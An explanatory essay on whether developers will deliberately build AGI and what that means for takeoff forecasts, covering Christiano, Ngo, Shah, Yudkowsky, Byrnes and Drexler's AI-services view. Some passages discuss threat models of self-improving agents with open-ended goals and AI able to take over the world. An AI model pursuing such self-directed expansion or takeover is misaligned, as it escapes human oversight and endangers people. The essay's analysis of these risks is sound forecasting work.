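# Will AI developers actually try to build AGI, and what does the answer change in takeoff forecasts?

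## What "trying to build AGI" means and what a takeoff forecast predicts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. For most of the field's history, AI programs were specialised, so a chess program could only play chess. The large language models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose, and a single trained model can write code, translate letters and answer medical questions. People disagree about whether any of these models amounts to AGI, and about whether the companies behind them are trying to build it.

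The second disagreement matters mostly to forecasters, who want to know how fast and in what order AI's abilities will grow during takeoff. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, in a looser use, from modest to transformative effects on the world. Some forecasters have argued that nobody will build AGI on purpose. On the side-effect view, developers will work on narrow tasks and general ability will emerge as a by-product. On the services view, which comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, many bounded AI services can together do everything a general agent could, so there is little reason to build such an agent. The two views lead to different forecasts, and both differ from what one would expect if rich companies pursue generality directly.

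### Competing definitions of AGI

The term "AGI" began among people who were certainly trying to build it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. A small group of researchers who thought their field had stopped aiming high enough rallied around the term. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel tells Musser that anyone who talked in the 1990s about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

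The best-known definition of AGI today is the economic one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both breadth and autonomy, and a system could have one without the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but emphasises measurable task performance and leaves out autonomous pursuit of goals.

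A rival definition is based on cognitive abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in human intelligence testing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI and leave "economy-level" AI to others.

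Some people don't require AGI to perform at a human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that, in this sense, AGI had already arrived. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, also from 2023, grades systems on both dimensions. It placed the language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and used a higher level, "Competent AGI", for what most people had previously meant by AGI.

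Whether anyone is trying to build AGI depends on the definition. Under the economic definition, a company that sells automation to offices, hospitals and law firms is moving towards AGI whether or not its staff care about general intelligence. The charter uses the plural "systems", so a large enough collection of specialised programs might also qualify, if they were autonomous enough. Under the cognitive definition, a single AI must have all ten abilities, so a developer who wanted AGI in that sense would have had to work on memory even if no customer was asking for it. If generality alone is enough, AGI already exists, and the question is whether developers were trying to build it.

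Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition chosen. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

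How developers use the term "AGI" is a poor guide to what they are doing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked at the press briefing whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition fitted to their own roadmap.

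It is safer, then, to judge developers by their conduct. A developer is directly pursuing AGI if it chooses its research, training and spending in order to make its systems more general, whatever it calls the goal. A company that names AGI as its goal on its website might not meet this definition.

### Three claims that often run together

Someone who says that nobody will build AGI on purpose may mean that no developer has AGI as a goal, or that no developer will build a single general agent. They often also predict that general ability will come anyway, as a by-product of other work. These are separate claims, and different observations would refute them.

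The claim that no serious developer will try to build AGI is false if read literally, because OpenAI wrote in its charter, "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". A defender can still argue that such statements have little effect on what companies do, and that in practice they train and fund whatever sells. A developer that gave up revenue or performance on a current product to make its systems broader would be strong evidence against this weaker claim. The claim would gain support if a developer shut down broad research as soon as a narrow product became more profitable.

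A single working example would refute the claim that nobody will build an AGI agent, but an intention to build one would not. An AGI agent here means a single system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals and can improve itself. A general-purpose model that answers questions and then stops doesn't qualify. Astra partly fits the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. Once a user gives it a goal, it can research a topic, build a website or install and troubleshoot software largely on its own. But those goals are bounded, so its work ends when, for example, the website is built. On a weaker form of the services view, somebody may build a general agent but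 few people will have reason to use it. That view would be wrong if customers kept choosing one general agent over a set of specialised services that did the same work as cheaply.

The by-product claim is the hardest of the three to test, because the most obvious evidence for it is ambiguous. Developers train large language models on a narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, and the models turn out to be able to do many other things. In Musser's account, Agüera y Arcas explains this by arguing that nobody can predict text well without knowing a good deal about the world, so mastering language opens up a broader capacity. That breadth looks like a by-product of the training task, but it may also be what the developer was aiming for, if a laboratory picks next-word prediction because its researchers expect breadth to result. Better evidence for the claim would be breadth that surprised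 developers who were after something else. Evidence against it would be breadth that appeared only where developers had selected for it, while systems built for narrow commercial tasks stayed narrow however large they grew.

Drexler's services view depends only on the claim about agents. It could be true even if OpenAI sincerely wants AGI. If a collection of services can count as AGI under the charter, it could be true even if OpenAI succeeds. The side-effect view depends on the by-product claim and at least the weaker claim about goals. It could be true whether or not the system that eventually appears is an agent.

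### How forecasters measure takeoff

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff have meant several things. The most quoted test comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period that ends before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. The two periods must not overlap, because a four-year period that included most of the one-year doubling would nearly always show a doubling too, and almost any growing economy would then meet the test for slow takeoff.

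Slow takeoff in this sense is still fast by ordinary standards. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

A comment in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, gives a simple model of where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is AI output plus human output, with human output set at 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 3 + 1 = 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. Total output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output would make this case "slow". If AI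 output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.5. The total has then grown by only half in the preceding four years, so this case counts as "fast", although growth is smooth in both cases. The commenter had given fast takeoff a 30% chance when proposing the test and had since moved to 40–50%.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output as a proxy at all. Output also depends on regulators, customers' habits and how long it takes to build things, so an AI system could become very capable inside a laboratory without changing the growth figures. Tom Davidson, who built a takeoff model based on computing power, used a measure closer to ability, the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years,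 with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

Both of these measure speed, whereas a discontinuity is a break in a trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the standard way to measure its size. When a single advance lands above the extended past trend, the size of the discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a score had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system added 50, that would be a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress.

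Extending the trend takes judgment, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first scooter of a given brand, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress. A takeoff can also be extremely fast without any discontinuity, if each step is only slightly bigger than the one before.

Whether a jump leads to AGI or follows it matters as much as the jump's size. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two hypotheses that people tend to lump together as "hard takeoff". *Sudden emergence* is a jump to AGI, in which AI systems remain fairly inconsequential until, over perhaps a day or a month, one emerges that thinks about as well as a person. *Explosive aftermath* is a jump from AGI, in which such a system quickly becomes far more capable than any human, for instance because it runs on more computing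 power or improves its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next.

A sudden arrival of AGI and very rapid progress afterwards could each happen without the other. A laboratory might build a human-level system unexpectedly and then find further progress as hard as before. Or AGI might arrive gradually, in a world that AI had already transformed, and progress might speed up dramatically afterwards. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel describes a gradual arrival in which systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems become broader. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most of it. In that scenario it is hard to say when AI reached human level, so a forecast that measures takeoff from that point has no clear starting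 date.

Whether developers are trying to build AGI matters mainly for predicting whether it will emerge suddenly. When many people work hard to improve something, they tend to build and use a mediocre version before a good one, so progress is fairly smooth. Properties of the same technology that they aren't working on can change abruptly. The standard example is human evolution, which went from apes to a species that builds power stations in a short stretch of evolutionary time. AI Impacts replies that evolution does not appear to have been optimising for the things humans are good at, so the leap is weak evidence about a process that does. *List of disagreements in AI safety* infers that the more AI researchers optimise for a proxy instead of general intelligence itself, the more their situation resembles evolution's and the more one should expect a discontinuity. However, pursuing a goal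 directly does not guarantee gradual progress. The Manhattan Project aimed directly at an atomic bomb and still went from no nuclear explosion to a full-sized one in a single test, because a chain reaction has a threshold. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, trying to build it directly would not make its arrival gradual.

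## The argument that AGI will arrive as a side effect, and the jump it predicts

The side-effect argument starts from human evolution. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced. It did not favour doing science or building machines.
2. Humans became able to do both anyway, only a few million years after their ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees. By evolutionary standards that is sudden.
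3. AI developers also select for something other than general ability, namely performance on narrow tasks that they can measure and sell.
4. General ability could therefore appear in AI as it did in humans, as a by-product and all at once, because nobody would have been building and improving mediocre versions of it.

Christiano discussed this argument in *Takeoff speeds* and rejected it. The argument predicts a jump in general ability. Scores on narrow tasks could still climb steadily until a general system turned out to be better at those tasks too.

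### How good the comparison with evolution is

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives figures that make the jump to human intelligence look abrupt. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees don't do much that monkeys can't, but humans have mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also tries converting evolutionary time into AI time. The seven million years between chimps and humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI since the mid-1950s is about a year. If that held, chimp-level AI would come only a year before human-level AI. Chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it is, because there is no reason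 for the two histories to run at the same relative speed.

To explain how neglect can produce a jump, Alexander imagines a company that has never had a sales department. Its engineers keep designing better products, but the company sells almost none of them. Then the chief executive remembers to hire salespeople, and sales go from near zero to millions overnight. Forecasters call such unused potential an overhang. But the story only works if the chief executive ignores an obvious source of profit for years, and the side-effect argument assumes that AI developers will do something similar.

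It also isn't clear that the jump was in individual intelligence. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe much of their success to group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of steps of learning, and nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Evolution passes on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. A fairly small change that let a species pass on its learning, as humans did by talking and teaching, could therefore bring enormous gains.

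AI developers have less of this waste to eliminate, because a trained model keeps what it learned in training and they can copy it. They still have some, because a model that forgets each conversation when it ends loses what it learned there, a little like the chimpanzee. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that humans gained their abilities abruptly and that evolution wasn't selecting for them. He thinks the tasks a chimp faces have little to do with technology, science or accumulated culture, so it would be unsurprising if simple changes to a chimp made it much better at all of these. He thinks the same happens in human technology, where features nobody is working on change rapidly all the time.

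Christiano rejects the claim that developers won't try to build AGI. He expects them to optimise for usefulness, and so to work on general ability if it is very useful. His summary, quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) exchange about the 2018 essay, is "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily."

He expects designers to give up things like speed or low cost to get generality as early as possible. The first general systems would then be much weaker than humans, and people would improve them. AI Impacts similarly concludes that selection for human-like success could probably have produced a creature with a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat worse at everything.

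Christiano argues that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, for the six months of enormous profits. Investors who expect AGI should therefore fund its weaker predecessors.

This reply applies only to usefulness. A measure that no customer or researcher cares about could still jump. General ability could also jump if it turned out not to be useful until it was nearly complete.

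### A toy example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on whether developers keep trying the general approach. Suppose narrow tools have a usefulness of 10 + 2*t*, where *t* is the time in years, so they start at 10 and gain 2 points a year. A general system would have a usefulness of 2^*t*, starting far behind at 1 but doubling every year. Suppose also that the general system's potential grows whether or not anyone builds one, for instance because computing power gets cheaper.

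The last column of the table shows how large the jump would be if developers first built a general system in that row's year. Like AI Impacts, it expresses the jump as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate.

| Year | Narrow tools | General system | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 4 | none |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 6 years |
| 6 | 22 | 64 | 21 years |
| 7 | 24 | 128 | 52 years |

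Developers who keep testing both approaches will switch at about *t* = 4.2, when both have a usefulness of about 18.4, so usefulness doesn't jump at the switch. If nobody builds the general system until *t* = 6, usefulness jumps from 22 to 64. The narrow tools, improving by 2 points a year, would have taken 21 years to gain those 42 points.

Even the developers who switch on time see fast progress. Their rate of improvement rises from 2 points a year to nearly 13 when they switch, and the usefulness of their systems doubles over the following year. By *t* = 6 they have reached 64, the same level the late developers reach, but they have had nearly two years to use and study systems with usefulness between 18 and 64.

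To switch on time, a developer also has to keep retesting the general system while the narrow tools are still better. At *t* = 2 the general system is worth 4 and the narrow tools are worth 14, so a developer who cares only about this year's product will try the general system, find it worse and drop it. Christiano wrote in 2018 that people could probably already build AIs that would learn anything given enough time, but didn't because such systems would be really slow and universality wasn't important to performance. His argument assumes that somebody will notice when those reasons no longer hold.

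### Ngo and Shah on what developers select for

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to evaluate Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He turned it into two questions:

- Could a few simple changes turn chimps, or some other animal, into far better builders of culture? Ngo gave this 50%.
- Will humans continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs? He gave this 30%.

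The chimp question is whether evolution missed a small change that would have given chimps human abilities. If it did, a developer looking for that change would have found it sooner. Alternatively, culture may not be very useful to an animal until the animal is nearly human in other ways, in which case usefulness would jump however hard developers tried to build AGI.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills. He put 45% on evolution not having selected directly for these skills, 40% on the skills not being very useful to less intelligent species, and 15% on the skills being too complex for those species to acquire. The first explanation fits Christiano's view best.

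The idea that culture becomes useful suddenly rests on a simple calculation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of transmission lasts on average 1/(1 − *p*) steps. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the average chain from 10 steps to 20, so a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Even if each skill has a sharp threshold, the number of skills a species can pass on might therefore grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the calculation wasn't conclusive, but thought copying accuracy probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

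One argument for the oversight explanation is that language needs a listener as well as a speaker. Evolution mostly selects individuals, so a lone animal with a slight gift for language gains little from it. But chimps behave altruistically, and that behaviour must have overcome a similar obstacle, perhaps by starting among relatives.

Ngo was more pessimistic about developers because whole fields can overlook simple ideas for a long time. His example is how AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. The effect of such an oversight depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If more computing power can substitute for a missing idea, growth in computing power will make progress smoother. If an idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows, finding it late means a bigger jump. The toy example assumes the second case, so an idea worth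 32 at *t* = 5 is worth 64 a year later. Ngo's best guess was that AI used to be in the first case and was moving into the second.

Developers may also know what they want and be unable to train for it. They shape a neural network's abilities indirectly, by setting a training task and running an optimisation process that adjusts the network until it does well. If nobody can write down a good task for the ability they care about, they will use something easier to measure and hope that the result generalises. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification" and gives the example of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that OpenAI trained on a measurable task in the hope of broader skills. Such a developer is aiming at general ability but may still get it as evolution did, as a side effect of optimising for something else.

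*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar but blunter objection, that researchers have mostly optimised many narrow proxies for intelligence and may not have a true measure of it until they have a much better theory.

#### What the two probabilities imply

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that Christiano's reply seems to need a yes to both questions. With Ngo's numbers, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so the commenter asked whether Ngo should be about 85% confident that the reply fails. Ngo had reported only a small update towards a very fast takeoff. He answered that by the fourth level of claim and counterclaim he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing, and that they had focused so narrowly that they were ignoring most of the relevant considerations.

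His caution seems reasonable. The multiplication treats the two questions as independent, but Ngo said they were closely tied. Also, if Christiano's reply fails, the human case is again some evidence for a jump in AI, but not nearly enough to justify an 85% chance of one.

Another commenter thought the chimp question pointed the other way. If simple changes transformed chimps, simple changes might transform neural networks too, so a yes would favour a fast takeoff. Ngo then explained that by "simple changes" he meant ones that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could bring about. A yes doesn't settle much on its own. If simple, powerful changes exist, progress should be fairly gradual as long as developers keep looking for them, but if developers look elsewhere, the result is the overhang that the side-effect argument predicts.

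#### Shah's objection

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to Ngo's framing. Ngo had described evolution as "dumb" in certain ways and expected humans to be dumb in similar ways. Shah replied that evolution was not selecting for intelligence or culture, but humans will be. Even if humans were no better at optimising than evolution, he would expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

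He gave the example of a physics student who learns a lot of mathematics along the way, and who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sharp jump that a graph of their ability in physics would not. It would be odd to call the jump an oversight in how the student learned algebra, because the student had been trying to learn physics.

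Ngo suggested a thought experiment that separates the two views fairly well. In it, someone keeps breeding the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did, at least if the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their path would look about as abrupt as the human one.

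Shah's argument about what evolution shows is stronger than Ngo's, since an animal that nobody was selecting for culture is poor evidence about systems that people select for usefulness. But developers can only select among systems that exist. In the toy example, the late developers judge every system they have by its usefulness and still get a 21-year jump, because nobody has built the general one. Ngo worried about long periods of looking in the wrong direction, and choosing well among the available systems doesn't prevent them.

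### Yudkowsky expects a deliberate project and a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, doesn't hold the side-effect view. In his part of Yudkowsky and Christiano, he responds to Christiano's section on it by saying he never expected AGI to be a side effect, except in the sense that people will develop many of the contributing technologies for other reasons. He expects AGI to come from an explicit AGI project because it is "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident". He also expects it to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale at the time.

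Yudkowsky thinks the human case is evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. Humans gained a huge number of abilities at once, so some fairly small addition to a chimp-like brain must open up many domains together. That is true whatever evolution was selecting for, and somebody building an AI on purpose could find a similar addition. So for Yudkowsky the jump doesn't come from neglect.

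He concedes part of Christiano's point, that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when people optimise for it, but says they were already doing so in 2021 with GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. Both covered a wide range of tasks shallowly. He also finds it plausible that the first truly general AI will be weaker than a human.

Yudkowsky objects that this falls well short of showing that takeoff will be slow. To meet Christiano's test, an AI would have to be general enough to double the economy, get past regulators and into wide use, and then go four years without improving into something far stronger or being overtaken by it. A weak general system might not stay weak for long if its developers gave it 100 times as much computing power. It might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code. On wide use, Yudkowsky says that people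 can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour wouldn't help the economy much.

Yudkowsky's model for a threshold is the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left. If the factor is 1.001 instead, their number grows about 22,000-fold. A small difference in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows enormously. He uses this against Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the gap between them might be a month, or an hour.

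Alexander also gives an illustration in which nothing special happens at the threshold. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about improvement on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Anyone who later found the right measure would see that growth had been steady throughout.

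*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives a further argument that direct optimisation could make jumps more likely. It treats the possible designs as a landscape in which height represents how good a design is. Evolution takes small steps, so if ability changed quickly along its route, the landscape must have some cliffs, where a small change in design makes a large difference to ability. A method that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement would be more likely to go over a cliff than one that wandered. A commenter replied that evolution had mostly been wandering with respect to intelligence, and began to select for it only very late. Progress after that could have been quick and continuous, without a cliff.

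Nobody in this debate knows what the landscape of possible AI designs looks like. We know from humans that a design can generalise far more widely than its near relatives, but that is very little evidence about whether developers will find useful intermediate designs first. Christiano persuaded Alexander that the chimp analogy shouldn't carry much weight, though Christiano wasn't certain of a gradual takeoff either.

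### Byrnes expects a small group with a different kind of AI

Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain works in order to make future AI safer, makes a more recent version of the case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks large language models will never scale to superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually discover a different, more brain-like kind of AI that does. He knows this is a minority view, and estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

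His main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, and the instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found yet.

On this view, most of the work comes before the new approach produces impressive results. Language models become powerful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of effort to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast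 scenario built around language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would need something like a single consumer gaming chip.

This takeoff would be sharp even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on an enormous increase in effort once AIs do the research, whereas Byrnes's forecast relies on the difficulty being low.

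Byrnes answers two Christiano-style objections. One is that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it by now. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, but gives examples of good ideas that could have come much earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time even if its answer isn't complicated.

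The other objection is that AI's advantages over people, such as speed and easy copying, would be available before AI reached human level. Developers could use them to make up for what a weaker system lacked, so there would be useful systems along the way. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff requires some obstacle that lets a system do impressive things but prevents it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that would be.

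His scenario also avoids Christiano's argument from money. A group that needs little computing power doesn't need early revenue to pay for it, and its engineers would do better to improve the current model than to prepare it for customers, so there might be no weaker product on the market.

Much of this is guesswork, and Byrnes presents the numbers that way. He also states his premise about language models without defending it there, and if they do keep improving all the way to AGI, his scenario may never begin. Even if he is right about them, better language models raise the standard a new kind of AI has to beat, which would make the jump in usefulness smaller.

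Still, nobody in his scenario is neglecting general intelligence. Large companies can pursue it through language models while a few researchers try another approach, and the jump comes when those researchers succeed. In the toy example, suppose the general system is useless until somebody finds a missing ingredient, and its usefulness then immediately becomes 2^*t*. If that happens at *t* = 6, usefulness still jumps from 22 to 64, even if developers have been trying every month from the start. Trying harder might bring the discovery forward to *t* = 5 and cut the jump from 21 years of progress to 6. Direct pursuit can shrink a jump like this one, but it doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff.

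## The argument that specialised services make general agents unnecessary

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree about how suddenly general AI will arrive, but all three expect people to want it. Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed that "comprehensive AI services" could do everything people want from such an agent. He was responding to writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), who pictured advanced AI as a single self-improving agent.

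Drexler expects AI services to become superhuman at one task after another, and he thinks AI research could speed up enough to count as an intelligence explosion. He thinks this could happen without a self-improving agent driving it.

### What a service is

In his summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. A very good one would need knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and a lot of knowledge about human motives to translate a novel. It could have more knowledge of the world than any person and still only translate. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from one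 string of characters to another.

Some services are agents. A self-driving car plans and acts, and Drexler is willing to call it an agent, but its task ends when it reaches the destination. He objects only to agents that have open-ended goals and rebuild themselves.

He also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. The expert could still solve them if a brain injury stopped him forming new memories. Software developers can separate the two completely. A car company can collect millions of miles of driving data a day, train a new version of its driving software centrally, test it and send it to every car, so no individual car needs to learn anything.

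A translation service can't drive a car, so a fixed list of services would never be general. Drexler therefore includes a service that creates new services. He argues that general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and that developing an ability is a task like any other. If the collection can build whatever service it lacks, it is general even though no single service is. In the talk, he said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI.

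### How the system would handle a new task

Suppose a hospital wants letters that tell patients, in their own language, what to do after they go home, and no existing service writes them. The hospital is an invented example, but the steps are Drexler's:

1. One service turns the hospital's request into a specification and asks about anything unclear, such as which languages it needs. Another, which predicts what people approve of, flags likely objections. Patients might not want to learn a diagnosis from a letter, for example.
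2. A design service proposes ways to do it. One is to connect an existing summariser to an existing translator. Another is to train a new model on old letters.
3. Development services build the system, mostly from ready-made components, and train it. Other services try to break it, perhaps by looking for cases where the letter leaves out an allergy.
4. The hospital gets a fixed version. A monitoring service collects errors and complaints from every hospital that uses it.
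5. The development services use the complaints to train a second version, test it and replace the first.

The letter-writing system never changes itself and contains no machinery for building AI. But the development services can also work on AI research. One of them might find a better training algorithm. The next versions of all the others are then trained with it and find further improvements faster. This is recursive improvement, though no single system improves itself. Human researchers already improve each other's tools in much the same way.

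Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, and therefore the parts of AI research that people still do. When he wrote, software could already design parts of neural networks and choose training settings better than people could, though people still had to define the range of options it searched.

The first premise, that AI can eventually do every human task, already implies that AI can do AI research, which is most of the conclusion. The more interesting claim is that this research divides into loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips or writing benchmarks, none of which needs universal competence. That seems right for much of the work, but it's less obvious for deciding which research questions are worth asking, which may draw on all the other tasks. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

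### "AGI agents offer no compelling value"

This is the title of section 12 of Drexler's report, where he considers two reasons for thinking that AGI agents are unavoidable. One is that self-improving AI might turn into an agent almost automatically. He thinks his account of automated research answers that. The other is that agents might be so valuable that people couldn't resist building them. His argument against this goes roughly as follows:

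1. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Scientific curiosity might lead someone to build an open-ended, self-directed agent, but commercial and military competition don't in themselves require one.
2. These jobs need different abilities, and no single job needs all of them.
3. Meeting new demands requires a general way of adding abilities. This is ordinary engineering, in which developers design, test, release and improve a product.
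4. An AGI agent would need all the same functions. It would hide them inside one opaque system, whereas services keep them in separate parts.
5. Developers can test and reuse separate parts, and independent services can check each other's work. Developers can also get there step by step from existing methods, whereas an AGI agent requires conceptual breakthroughs.
6. So there is no compelling practical reason to build an AGI agent, which would be harder and riskier.

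No single job needs every ability, but that doesn't by itself make general agents unnecessary. Employers already hire people who can do far more than the job requires, because they can't hire a person's abilities separately. If one general system turns out to be cheaper to make than a hundred narrow ones, its unused abilities are no reason to avoid it.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives an analogy that supports Drexler. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun, each better at its job than the body. The analogy works if mental abilities get in each other's way as physical ones do, as a crane's counterweight would ruin a racing car. But by Drexler's own account, knowing chemistry makes a system better at translating, which suggests that some mental abilities help each other.

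Drexler also makes services and agents equally capable more or less by definition. He says that "comprehensive" is meant to be equivalent to "general", so anyone who thinks an agent could do more has either misunderstood his model or doubts that it is feasible. That is a fair definition, but customers will compare the systems actually on sale, so the argument depends heavily on which kind is easier to build and works better.

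Drexler still thinks it likely that "AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". Many people want to build an AGI agent, and services that can build any AI system can presumably build that one too. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and describes AGI as a possible offshoot of developing services. He hoped that services would come first and leave time to prepare defences, though Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, doubted there would be such a gap.

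### The cost of building AGI

Some economic arguments against building AGI don't depend on Drexler's model. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a short forum post, points out that most companies using machine learning use simple models, because no competent data scientist would choose a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. Few companies can afford the largest models anyway.

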